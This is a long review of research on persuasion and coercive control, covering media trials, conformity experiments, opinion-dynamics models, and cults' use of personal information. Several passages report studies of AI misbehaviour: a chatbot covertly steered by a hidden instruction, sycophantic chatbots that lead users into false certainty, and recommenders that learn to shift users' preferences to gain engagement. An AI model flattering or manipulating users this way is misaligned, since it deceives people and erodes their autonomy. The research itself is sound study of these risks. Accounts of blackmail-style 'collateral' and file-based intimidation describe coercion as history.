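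Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, ran a seven-month trial with 4,720 people in Türkiye. They used one fact about each participant, their political side, and mostly assigned them news outlets from the other side. Participants followed an outlet on social media, received its headlines every week and could earn money in monthly quizzes. Opposition outlets made people 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the ruling party, and pro-government outlets made them 5 points more likely to. Strong partisans changed somewhat less. A year later, people were still reading their assigned outlets more, but only the pro-government outlets still affected party attitudes.

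After four months, the readers of pro-government news had become slightly more hostile to the ruling party. By the seventh month this had reversed, so a four-month trial would have given the opposite result.

In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators for five months. Participants who could earn money in quizzes about these creators ended up about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those who followed non-political creators, but were no more likely to vote or protest. An algorithm had matched the creators to each person's interests, so tailoring may explain part of the effect. Creators who rarely mentioned politics had about as much influence as openly political ones. The effects were largest among people who trusted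 their creators and felt connected to them, which suggests that even a one-sided relationship makes information more persuasive.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either a chronological feed or one personalised by X's algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 SD towards conservative positions on policy and current events, though not in party loyalty. People who switched away from the algorithm did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off.

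The effects of new information therefore seem to last longest when people keep seeing it. The Beijing students kept reading and the X users kept following their new accounts, while the Fox viewers went back to Fox. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a hidden instruction to a chatbot moved users' views by 0.17 SD, but only 0.03 SD remained nine weeks after the instruction was removed. Continued exposure is not always enough. In Türkiye, the new readers of opposition outlets kept reading them, but most of the effect still faded.

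### Asch's unanimous groups

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch put a student in a room with six to eight others and asked each of them to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were actors, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants went along with them on 36.8 per cent of those rounds, whereas people judging alone were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the participants never gave in.

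Participants made only about a quarter as many errors when one actor gave the right answers. Errors also fell, to about 9 per cent of answers, when one actor gave an answer further from the truth than the majority's. That answer was no help in judging the line, which suggests that a dissenting actor helped mainly by breaking the group's unanimity.

Asch also took the ally away from some participants. When the ally joined the majority halfway through, participants conformed about as often as if they had never had one. Their errors rose less when he left the room with an excuse. Participants also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, so much of the conformity was public agreement with answers they didn't believe.

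Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 Swiss students and found an error rate of 33 per cent. Paying one franc for each correct answer lowered it to 25 per cent. They then had the actors all say yes or all say no to general political questions. When the question was whether trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants said yes after the actors had said yes, and 29 per cent said yes after the actors had said no.

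The average gap over five such questions was 38 percentage points. This overstates the influence of one group, because it compares groups pushing in opposite directions. If each had equal influence, a single group would have moved about 19 per cent of the students. Nobody later asked the students what they thought in private, so they may have changed their answers but not their opinions.

Some replications of Asch's experiment have found little or no conformity. In 1980, Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer tested British science and engineering students and found one conforming answer in 396 trials. They later came close to Asch's result with young men on probation, using probation officers as the actors, so conformity may depend on how much a person has to fear from disagreeing. Franzen and Mader also describe two Japanese studies that found no conformity, one in ten men and the other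 in ten people who earned money for their own correct answers. But such small groups cannot rule out a moderate effect, and a review of 44 close replications found an average error rate of 25 per cent.

Franzen and Mader also measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits to find out who conforms. Only openness to experience had a clear relationship with conformity, though their personality test was very short and a better one might predict more. On these results, an experimenter could predict roughly how many wrong answers a group of students would give, but would have little idea which students would give them.

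### Newcomb's students at Bennington

Asch's groups lasted for minutes, but the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied people who lived for years among others with different politics. Between 1935 and 1939 he followed the students of Bennington College, a new women's college in rural Vermont where he taught. Most came from wealthy, conservative families, but the teachers and older students mostly supported President Roosevelt's New Deal or were further to the left.

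In the 1936 presidential election, 62 per cent of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, about the same share as among their parents. The share was 43 per cent among second-year students and about 15 per cent among third- and fourth-year students. Nobody had designed a separate appeal for each student, but students with liberal views were admired at the college and tended to become its leaders.

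The students who stayed conservative had often kept close ties to their parents or to a small circle of friends, and some had hardly noticed what the rest of the college thought. Lofland and Stark reported something similar about outside ties among religious converts.

The Bennington study was not an experiment, since the students had chosen the college and some who disliked it may have left. Newcomb reduced this problem by testing the same students in successive years, and found much smaller differences between first-year and older students at two other colleges. But he could not separate the influence of friends from that of teachers, courses and the events of the 1930s.

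When Newcomb traced the women again in the early 1960s, most were still liberal. About 60 per cent had preferred Kennedy in 1960, far more than one would expect of wealthy women from such families. In 1984, nearly three quarters of the women whom Newcomb and two colleagues reached preferred Ronald Reagan's opponent, although Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

Newcomb thought the women's views had lasted partly because they had chosen liberal husbands and friends. Those who had returned to conservative views more often had conservative husbands. People who leave a setting can prolong its influence by choosing similar company, as X users did with the accounts they kept following. The Bennington women had changed enough to want such company, so theirs is a better case of conversion than any in Asch's experiments.

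### Isolation and lost sleep

After the false confessions in Korea, Canada's Defence Research Board paid for experiments on isolation at McGill University in Montreal. Donald Hebb's group paid male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small room. Goggles blurred their vision, cuffs and gloves limited what they could touch, and a steady hum covered other sounds. Many gave up within two or three days.

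While they lay there, the students could ask to hear recordings that argued for the existence of ghosts and telepathy. Their belief in these things increased more than that of students who heard the same recordings in ordinary conditions, and a few later looked for books on the subject. This suggests that bored, isolated people will listen to almost anything, but belief in ghosts may be easier to change than political or religious beliefs.

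In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Suedfeld kept students in darkness and silence for 24 hours and played them a message in favour of Turkey, a country few of them had strong views about. Isolation made the message more persuasive, mainly for students who tended to think about issues in simple terms. Knowing how a student thought would therefore have helped predict whether their views would change.

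Expectations may explain some of the effects of isolation. In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put 20 men in an ordinary room for four hours without blocking their senses. Half had first signed a release form and learned about a "panic button". They showed more symptoms associated with sensory deprivation, such as restlessness and trouble concentrating, than the other half. Orne and Scheibe did not test persuasion, but volunteers at McGill may also have guessed what the experiment was about.

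The best evidence on sleep comes from a 2016 experiment by Steven Frenda and colleagues with 88 students. The students worked on computers after a warning that pressing the Escape key could destroy the study's data. Later, half of them slept overnight and the other half stayed awake. In the morning the researchers asked everyone to sign a false statement that they had pressed the key. Half of the sleepless students signed at the first request, compared with 18 per cent of the rested ones. After a second request, the figures rose to 68 and 39 per cent.

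Students who did well on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers were less likely to sign. With 44 people in each group, the true difference between sleep-deprived and rested students at the first request could be anywhere from about 13 to 51 percentage points. Signing also had almost no consequences for the students, and the signature does not show that they believed they had pressed the key. One night without sleep can evidently produce compliance, but signing under these conditions is much less serious than confessing to espionage. Nearly two in five rested students also signed when asked twice.

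### Which part does most

To compare these results, one can convert the shares of people who gave an answer into standard deviations (SD) by assuming that people's readiness to give it follows a bell curve. The effect is Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the curve. For sleep loss, shares of 50 and 18 per cent give an effect of about 0.9 SD.

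| Change | Study | What people did | Effect in SD | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous group, judging lines | Asch | Gave wrong answers aloud | About 2 | Not measured |
| Unanimous group, political questions | Franzen and Mader | Gave opinions aloud | About 1.3 between opposite groups | Not measured |
| Two or three years at college | Newcomb | Chose a presidential candidate | About 1.3, not randomised | Most of it, for decades |
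| One night without sleep | Frenda and colleagues | Signed a false statement | About 0.9 | Not measured |
| Uncensored news, with quizzes | Chen and Yang | Reported knowledge, views and plans | About 0.2 | Still present a year after payments ended |
| A month of CNN | Broockman and Kalla | Rated politicians and news channels | About 0.1 to 0.2 | Almost nothing after two months |
| Seven weeks of X's algorithm | Gauthier and colleagues | Reported political views | 0.12 | Not measured |

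Changing people's contacts appears to have the most influence. It produced the largest immediate effects and, at Bennington, the most lasting one. But the comparison is somewhat biased against information, because Fox viewers had held their political views for years, while people judging the length of a line had no long-held opinion to give up. The large laboratory effects are also mostly compliance, and Bennington changed its students' information along with their contacts. The isolation studies are too old and too varied to give a reliable figure.

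### Whether one open channel is enough

In Asch's experiments, an ally who spoke up in front of the participant at the moment of pressure cut errors by about three quarters. By contrast, free access to the world's press had almost no effect on students in Beijing, who had to look for foreign news themselves and mostly did not expect it to be worth the trouble.

Chen and Yang also measured whether students without access to uncensored news learned it from their roommates. They asked about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on offshore wealth, news of which China had censored. Of the students without a roommate who read foreign news, 56 per cent could answer the question, compared with 78 per cent of those with one such roommate. This was an unusually big story, and across 11 news events an informed roommate passed on the news only about 12 per cent of the time. Effects on these students'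 attitudes were mixed, so a roommate can pass on facts without changing a student's politics.

A coercive group may therefore find an unread newspaper easier to tolerate than a member who disagrees aloud. It can ban everyone from voicing doubts without knowing whom a dissenter would influence. This fits the efforts of the captors in Korea to stop prisoners from talking freely, and the case of the psychotherapy organisation whose clients rebelled after hearing one another's complaints. But Asch's ally lost his effect when he joined the majority, so a group may restore its unanimity by making a dissenter recant.

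### How far short trials can stand in for months of immersion

Small effects could add up over months, or each could fade before the next arrives. Suppose each week of exposure adds 0.1 SD. If half of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total will never exceed 0.2 SD, but if only a tenth fades, it will approach 1 SD. Yet after two weeks the totals would be 0.15 and 0.19 SD, and a trial would need almost 10,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

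*Dynamic Persuasion* found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. It also concluded that a trial would need an unrealistic number of people to detect how the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media add up. A small effect after a month is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a year's exposure, and the reversal in Türkiye suggests that even the direction can change.

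The trials also changed one thing at a time. Fox viewers who watched CNN stayed in their own homes, kept the same friends and slept as usual. The parts of milieu control may reinforce one another. For example, a lecture may be more convincing to someone who is tired and has no one else to talk to. The closest experiments to such a combination isolated people and played them recorded propaganda, for days at most. Participants in every trial could quit without losing their home or friends, so no trial included the exit costs that Zablocki thought kept people in groups.

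Trials can also exaggerate effects. Researchers recruit volunteers, often pay them to follow the material, and usually ask for their views soon afterwards. A group that relies on people's own interest may get less attention for its lectures than Broockman and Kalla got for CNN by paying people to watch.

The Bennington study comes closest to testing long immersion, and the change there was about six times as large as in Beijing. Bennington students could read any newspaper, write home and leave whenever they liked. Some of the difference may be due to selection and to the politics of the 1930s. But if even half of the difference came from living at the college, years among people one admires can change beliefs far more than the news trials did, without hunger, threats or confinement.

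## Mathematical models of influence without knowledge of the person

A mathematical model can represent a group that controls everything people hear but knows nothing about them and never reacts to what they do, a situation no experiment has arranged. The model can show when a person's starting point would matter, though it cannot prove that real people would respond as its equations require.

### A fixed group and a person who can change

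In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model in which each person's opinion is a number. At every step, that opinion becomes a weighted average of the opinions around them and the one they started with. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) reports that experiments have supported the model in small and medium-sized groups, which is not true of many models of opinion.

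The simplest case is one person in a group whose view never changes. Call the group's view 1 and the outside world's view 0. At each step the person gives weight a to the group, b to the outside world and s to his original view x₀. The remaining weight goes to what he thinks now, x:

new view = (1 − s − a − b)·x + s·x₀ + a·1 + b·0

He stops changing when the new view equals the old one, which gives

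long-run view = (s·x₀ + a) / (s + a + b)

The weights stay the same whatever the person says or does, so the model counts as influence without prediction even if that term rules out adjusting to the person's responses. The table compares two people who start at 0.1 and 0.9 and each give the group a weight of 0.2.

| Weight on original view (s) | Weight on outside view (b) | Person starting at 0.1 ends at | Person starting at 0.9 ends at |
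|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

When both s and b are zero, the gap between the two people shrinks by a fifth at each step. It starts at 0.8, falls below 0.09 after ten steps and eventually disappears. Someone who is harder to influence, giving the group a weight of only 0.02, also ends at 1 but takes about 34 steps to get halfway there. A controller who could shut out every other influence would therefore know where everyone would end up, but not how long it would take.

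With a little outside influence, both people settle at 0.8. Their starting views still make no difference, and the one who arrived at 0.9 ends up slightly less committed. But how people weigh the group against the outside world now matters, and someone who gives them equal weight ends at 0.5. Halving the outside weight raises the long-run view from 0.8 to 0.89, and so does doubling the group's weight. A group can therefore make up for an unconvincing message by isolating its members.

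When people stay attached to their original views, the differences between them no longer disappear. With s at 0.1 and no outside influence, a third of the original gap remains permanently. More pressure from the group reduces the gap but cannot remove it. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so the group's weight can be at most 0.9, which still leaves the two people 0.08 apart. One could read the attacks on a prisoner's past in Peking as an attempt to lower s, although nobody measured it there.

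In the model, if a member who has reached 1 leaves the group and goes home, where the group has no influence and b is 0.05, he loses half of the change in about 14 steps. If he leaves but keeps company with people who influence him in the proportions given in the table's second row, he stays near 0.8. This could explain why released prisoners mostly returned to their old views while the Bennington women, many of whom chose liberal husbands and friends, did not. Nothing in the equation corresponds to conversion, because a belief in the model lasts only as long as something keeps supporting it.

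In a larger group, members also influence one another. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with four people whose opinions start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, where the third never changes his mind. If the others have no attachment to their original views, they all end at 0.6. A leader who never changes his mind can win over people he never speaks to, as long as his influence reaches them through others. A second such person with a different view prevents this. Someone who listens equally to himself and to two people with fixed, opposite views ends up halfway between them, wherever he began. A group therefore has good reason to expel a dissenter it cannot persuade.

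So many of these models end in complete agreement that the psychologist Robert Abelson asked in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get lasting division. Friedkin and Johnsen's answer was stubbornness, which *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) defines as attachment to the opinion a person held when the discussion began. Real groups often stay divided, so cases with no stubbornness (s = 0) are probably the exception.

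### Messages that people can reject

In the Friedkin and Johnsen model, the group pulls hardest on the people who disagree with it most. But people may dismiss a message too far from what they already think. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) includes this effect in its model. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the recommender's goal is to bring everyone to 1. At each step, people's opinions move towards a mixture of their neighbours' opinions and their own response to a message u. For someone with opinion x, that response is u·exp(−α(u − x)²), where a higher α means that people accept a narrower range of messages.

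They first suppose that everyone gets the same message forever. When α is 4, a message of 0.5 brings everyone to 0.5, whatever they thought before. For messages above about 0.78, the result depends on people's starting opinions. Solving the equation for a message of 0.9 and a group whose members agree shows that the group ends at 0.9 if it starts above about 0.55, and at about 0.05 if it starts lower. The stronger message therefore does much worse than the weaker one with a sceptical audience.

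Part of this failure comes from how the equation treats rejection. People who ignore a message drift towards zero, when one would expect them to keep their opinion.

Grünter and colleagues then let the recommender choose a separate message for each person, somewhat ahead of that person's current opinion. For someone at 0 the best message is about 0.35, and for someone at 0.5 it is about 0.68. This brings everyone to 1, whatever their starting opinion. The recommender needs each person's current opinion, but it does not need to plan ahead, because the best message for the next step is also the best in the long run.

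The same equation allows a method that needs no knowledge of individuals. If everyone hears messages at 0.5 until they have all settled there, then at 0.7, then 0.9 and finally 1, they all end at 1. The recruiters at Boonville similarly led guests through a standard sequence, from a dinner to a weekend to a course. However, the calculation assumes that people are equally sensitive and that all of them stay until the last message.

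### True facts chosen to persuade

Someone who controls what people hear can also mislead them without lying. Suppose a listener thinks the odds are 1 to 100 that a claim is true. He then hears ten independent facts, all of them true, and each would double the odds if it came from a fair sample. His only mistake is to assume that nobody selected the facts, so he doubles the odds ten times. This multiplies them by 1,024, to just over 10 to 1 in favour, and raises his confidence in the claim from about 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

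The speaker needs no information about the listener for this. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 10,000 would be at about 1 to 10 after ten facts and over 100 to 1 after twenty. As with the isolated person in the opinion model, the starting point affects how long persuasion takes but not what the listener ends up believing, unless he had ruled the claim out completely.

If a listener knows that a speaker would have presented ten favourable facts whether or not the claim was true, he should learn nothing from them. In practice, he has to guess how many facts the speaker had to choose from. Suppose that 60 per cent of the relevant facts favour the claim if it is true, and 30 per cent do if it is false. A speaker with a hundred facts can almost certainly find ten favourable ones either way, so they are almost no evidence for the claim. But a speaker with only twelve facts would be about 400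 times as likely to find ten favourable ones if the claim were true than if it were false, so they are strong evidence even if the listener suspects that the speaker selected them.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) concludes that having more data helps the speaker, whether or not the data are informative, because the listener cannot tell what the speaker has left out. Economists have also shown that listeners can draw conclusions from silence. If a seller could easily prove that a car has never been in an accident but does not do so, the buyer should suspect that it has been in one. According to *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), which summarises this research, journalists who select which true observations to report can still distort the beliefs of people who do not correct for the selection.

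Suspicion of this kind requires some idea of what is missing. A prisoner in Peking who could read only Communist newspapers knew that someone had selected his news, but he could not tell what a free press would have printed. Molko did not know for twelve days that a church was involved, so he could not seek out its critics. A controller who hides the selection as well as the facts can persuade people who would otherwise have discounted what they heard.

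### Chatbots that agree with their users

A speaker with ten chosen facts has a claim to sell. A sycophantic chatbot may have none, and simply supports whatever its user has just said. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could lead even a perfectly logical user to a false belief. Their simulated user starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and has a conversation of 100 rounds. Each round has four steps:

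- The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she has a 70 per cent chance of saying so.
- The bot receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth.
- The bot makes one claim about the evidence. An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever claim best supports the user's statement, even if it is false.
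- The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 per cent and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer.

A naive user treats every reply as impartial, so each one multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). She becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once she has heard twelve more replies for it than against it. An impartial bot would produce that surplus less than 1 per cent of the time. The rate of false certainty was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50 per cent when all of them were.

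The danger comes from feedback between the user's opinion and the bot's replies. Suppose a user believes the falsehood and repeats it in every round. An impartial bot supports her 40 per cent of the time, so the evidence gradually moves her back towards the truth. If more than one reply in six is sycophantic, she hears support more than half the time and tends to become surer the longer she talks. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that measured sycophancy at 50 to 70 per cent in the leading models of the time. In their simulation, a bot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled naive users less often than a sycophantic one did.

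They then tried two remedies. One stopped the bot from making false claims, so it could only choose between its two true pieces of evidence. This reduced false beliefs but did not eliminate them. Each piece has a 40 per cent chance of favouring the falsehood, so at least one of the two will do so 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who repeats the falsehood will therefore tend to become more confident in it if more than about 42 per cent of the replies are sycophantic.

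The other remedy was to warn the user that the bot might be sycophantic. This informed user estimates how sycophantic the bot is as she talks to it. She did much better than a naive user, but a bot that was sycophantic up to half the time still misled her more often than an impartial one did. When the bot was sycophantic more often than that, she could easily detect it, and her rate of false beliefs fell. She was more vulnerable to the bot that told only the truth than to the one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to notice than lies.

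The "ideal Bayesians" of the title include a naive user who reasons perfectly from a false belief about the bot, and most of the harm comes from that belief. If a user's assumptions about the bot are right and she starts undecided, her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of a falsehood is provably at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. A warning that people fully understood and applied would therefore remove most of the danger in this model, but real users may not apply it. Chandra and colleagues point out that two men whose delusions became well known had suspected their chatbots of flattery and carried on. Even a very low rate of delusion would affect many people if a billion use chatbots.

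The bot in this model reacts to the user in every round, but it makes no forecast and has no goal. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the users become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood, depending on what they happened to say early on. Someone therefore could not use this bot to make a particular user believe a particular thing.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a more general version of this result. Suppose a chatbot produces examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user proposes, and the user takes them for independent evidence. Averaged over many users, belief in each hypothesis stays the same, but each user becomes increasingly certain. If the initial evidence makes one hypothesis 70 per cent likely and another 30 per cent, about 70 users in 100 will end up convinced of the first and 30 of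 the second. One could forecast these shares without knowing which users would be in which group.

They tested the idea on 557 people who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another example. When the chatbot drew even numbers at random, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without special instructions. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group and rose by 5 points in the GPT-5.1 group. The task took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so the experiment supports the mechanism but cannot show that the mechanism produces lasting delusions.

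*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) uses a different kind of model to study what it takes to get out of a false belief. The strength of the feedback between a chatbot and its user is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, so reducing either one weakens it. An evenly balanced user returns to being undecided if the feedback is below a critical strength, but moves to one side or the other if it is above. At twice the critical strength, she settles, by their equation, at about 90 per cent confidence in whichever view she first leaned towards.

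Outside evidence then has to pass a threshold to free a believer. In the same example, evidence at a little over half that threshold only lowers her confidence from 90 to about 87 per cent, though it would lead an undecided user to the truth. Feedback can therefore make a person's history matter more, whereas history ceased to matter in the isolated group with no attachment to old views. Ghosh and colleagues chose a simple equation for the bot's responses to keep the mathematics manageable, and they did not fit it to real conversations.

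### Systems that profit from predictable users

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system can be rewarded for changing people even if nobody intended this. Social media companies typically reward their algorithms for getting clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by learning what a user likes, or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm would get more clicks by making users more extreme. In terms of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula, the system would be reducing its errors by steering.

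Whether a system gains by changing a user depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a user clicks on half of what she sees. Showing her unfamiliar material would lower this to 40 per cent for ten rounds, so a system that considers only the next click would not do it. But her rate would then rise to 80 per cent, and over 100 rounds she would click 76 times (10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.8) instead of 50.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts that recommender systems could in principle make people more predictable, but doubts Russell's claim that they already have. It argues that doing so is hard and might gain little compared with showing people what they like now. The post also distinguishes changes in preferences from changes in information. Someone who discovers a new channel and watches all its videos has become easier to predict,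 but may have wanted such videos all along. A comment there notes that Facebook had experimented with a planning algorithm to decide when to send notifications, which suggests that at least one company had a system of the relevant type.

Russell later helped test the argument in a simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender trained to maximise immediate engagement with one trained to maximise it over a longer period. The long-term system pushed simulated users away from their original tastes and into one small region of possible preferences. The short-term system shifted them in the same way, but less. The long-term system scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-term system. Judged by users' original preferences, however, the long-term system's recommendations scored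 about zero (−0.08), while the short-term system's scored 1.99.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-term system with a penalty for moving users away from their original preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its value to users, judged by their original preferences, rose to 6.21. A company could discourage such shifts if it could estimate them well enough, though it would lose some engagement.

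The simulation shows that the incentive Russell describes can produce the behaviour he fears, but Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed it so that the recommender would benefit from manipulation. They made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, and assumed that people adapt their tastes to what they expect to see. All the users also started with similar preferences, so the fact that they ended up with similar ones does not show that the system could have the same effect on very different people. The recommender also used each user's record of choices, so this is not a case of influence without information about the person.

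*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes another simulation, in which a recommender system learned by trial and error to work out a user's politics, shift them and then recommend content to suit the new taste. It did this to every type of user except centrists, whom it could not noticeably shift, and it gave them what they already liked. The algorithm had no explicit theory of its users, but it came to treat them differently according to whether they could be influenced.

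Extremity can also reinforce itself. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes an earlier model with a single user, in which recommendations made her opinions more extreme and her extremity made her more engaged. The system's builders may not foresee these effects. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that human preferences are so complex and noisy that it can be impossible to predict exactly how a recommender will influence its users. In that case, the system would still learn from the individual's response even though nobody had predicted it.

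### What changes when people can leave

These models treat belief as a number or a set of probabilities and mostly assume that people say what they think. They cannot represent the Chinese soldier who shouted slogans he despised without a second number for what he says. They also leave out hunger, tiredness and fear, except as possible reasons for a change in the weights. Nobody knows the weights for a real commune, so the models cannot predict how long beliefs there would take to change. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only belief, although people in such spirals often withdraw from friends too. Chatbot users' own records can document that withdrawal better than a simulation can.

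The most serious omission from these models is that people can leave. Everyone in the Friedkin and Johnsen example stays until the equation settles, whereas most people who attended the London workshops never joined. Even in a short experiment, more people can drop out of one group than another. In Batista and Griffiths's study, 16 per cent of those who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose chatbot kept confirming their guesses. If everyone missing from the random group had failed to find the rule, about a quarter of that group would still have found it, so the main result holds. But people may be more likely to leave a source that contradicts them.

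People can also stay and ignore part of what they are offered. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who decide whether to look at recommended content and can refuse it to keep their opinions from drifting. In the opinion model, such a person would lower the weight *a* in response to pressure, and the controller could no longer set that weight in advance.

The first example means something different if members can leave. Suppose s and b are zero, and a member's chance of leaving at each step is one fifth of the distance between their view and the group's. Someone who starts at 0.1 has an 18 per cent chance of leaving at the first step, compared with 2 per cent for someone who starts at 0.9. Those who stay move closer to the group and become less likely to leave. In the end, about 39 per cent of those who started at 0.1 remain, and 90 per cent of those who started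 at 0.9.

People's starting views largely decided who stayed, though a visitor might not realise this because all the remaining members hold exactly the group's view. If making it harder to leave halves the chance of leaving at every step, the share of sceptics who remain rises from 39 to 63 per cent, while the share of sympathisers who remain rises only from 90 to 95 per cent.

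## What knowing the individual adds

A mathematical model can reduce a person to a single number, but real coercive groups, like the officials who sought what Lifton called "full observational control", have worked hard to learn about their members. They collected a great deal of information, though they forecast little. A group can use this information to choose whom to approach, to adjust the pressure on a member, or to blackmail them, and these uses require very different amounts of knowledge.

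### Autobiographies and confessions

After the Communists took power in China, they organised study groups of ten or twelve people in villages, schools, factories and jails. According to Schein, everyone in a group had to write a detailed autobiography, and people who could not write dictated theirs to a scribe. The group then searched each life story for the sources of "reactionary tendencies".

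Lifton thought such demands could work on almost anyone. He wrote that people vary greatly in how easily they feel guilt and shame, but that nobody is free of them. A group that makes everyone confess therefore does not need to know beforehand what a member is ashamed of, because the member will reveal it.

Lifton also saw that confession was a poor way to learn what people currently thought. Once it became a regular duty, members focused on performing well and gave up small secrets to protect more important ones. The pressure also created new secrets, often doubts about the movement or resentment of it. Leaders who relied on confessions would have learned a lot about a member's past but much less about whether he planned to leave.

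### Scientology's auditing files

Scientology, the movement founded by L. Ron Hubbard in the 1950s, keeps unusually detailed records on its members. In "auditing", a member answers questions while holding two metal cylinders connected to an E-meter, which registers changes in the body's electrical resistance. The auditor writes down the answers and puts them in the member's folder. Many questions come from printed lists. A "security check" that Hubbard issued in 1961 asked about thefts, sexual conduct and unkind thoughts about Hubbard.

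Recruiters also look for personal information, though they need much less of it. Hubbard taught Scientologists to find a stranger's "ruin", the problem spoiling the person's life, and to offer Scientology as the remedy. A recruiter can learn this in a few minutes by asking.

Inside the movement, a case supervisor reads a member's folder after a session and decides what the auditor should do next. The supervisor does not have to foresee how the member will respond to a whole course of auditing, because the folder shows how the last session went. The supervisor adjusts to results as a thermostat does, but with much better information.

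The church also used the files for internal security. In December 1969, Hubbard's wife, Mary Sue, ordered staff of the Guardian's Office, the church's legal and intelligence arm, to make full use of the organisation's files, including those from auditing, against infiltrators and members who might turn on the church. In 1984, Judge Paul Breckenridge of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled on the church's suit against Gerald Armstrong, a former member who had taken documents about Hubbard's life. Breckenridge found that staff had searched supposedly confidential auditing folders for material with which to intimidate or harass people, and called the practice "repugnant and outrageous". In 1989, a California appeal court held in Larry Wollersheim's case that the constitution's protection of religion did not cover improper disclosure of what a member had said in auditing.

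The church says auditing is confidential, and it closed the Guardian's Office in the early 1980s. The rulings concern particular people and mostly the conduct of that office, so they don't establish how many members stayed because of their files. But a member who has heard of one such case may worry about what is in their own folder, even if no one threatens them.

### NXIVM's collateral

Keith Raniere led NXIVM, a company near Albany, New York, that sold self-improvement courses. In 2015 a secret women's group called DOS formed inside it, in which "masters" recruited "slaves" who were supposed to recruit slaves of their own. According to federal prosecutors in Brooklyn, a master approached a woman she knew, often from the courses, and told her she could learn about the group only after handing over "collateral" to guarantee her silence. Women gave nude photographs, rights to their property,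 and letters or videos containing damaging claims about themselves or their families.

Recruits learned what they had joined only after giving the first collateral. Masters then asked for more, usually every month, and the women believed the group would release the collateral if they left or talked. Masters also hid from recruits that a man, Raniere, led DOS. Some of the women were ordered to have sex with him. A jury convicted Raniere of sex trafficking, racketeering and other crimes in 2019, and a judge sentenced him to 120 years in prison.

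The masters left each woman to work out what she could least bear to have published, so they did not need a theory of her fears. If her first offer was too mild, they could ask for something more damaging. Some of the collateral consisted of false claims, so a woman with nothing to hide could still supply it. In Zablocki's terms, each recruit created her own exit cost. Handing over the first instalment also made the next harder to refuse, because she now had something to lose.

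Choosing whom to approach took more judgment. The masters recruited women who already trusted them and had often taken NXIVM courses for years. Most strangers would presumably have refused to hand over a nude photograph to hear about the group. Several women left in 2017 despite the collateral they had given, and some described the group to The New York Times.

### Whether anyone could have predicted who would give in

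None of these groups is known to have written down forecasts that anyone could now check. The best substitute is research comparing people who gave in with people who did not, to see whether anything knowable beforehand distinguished them.

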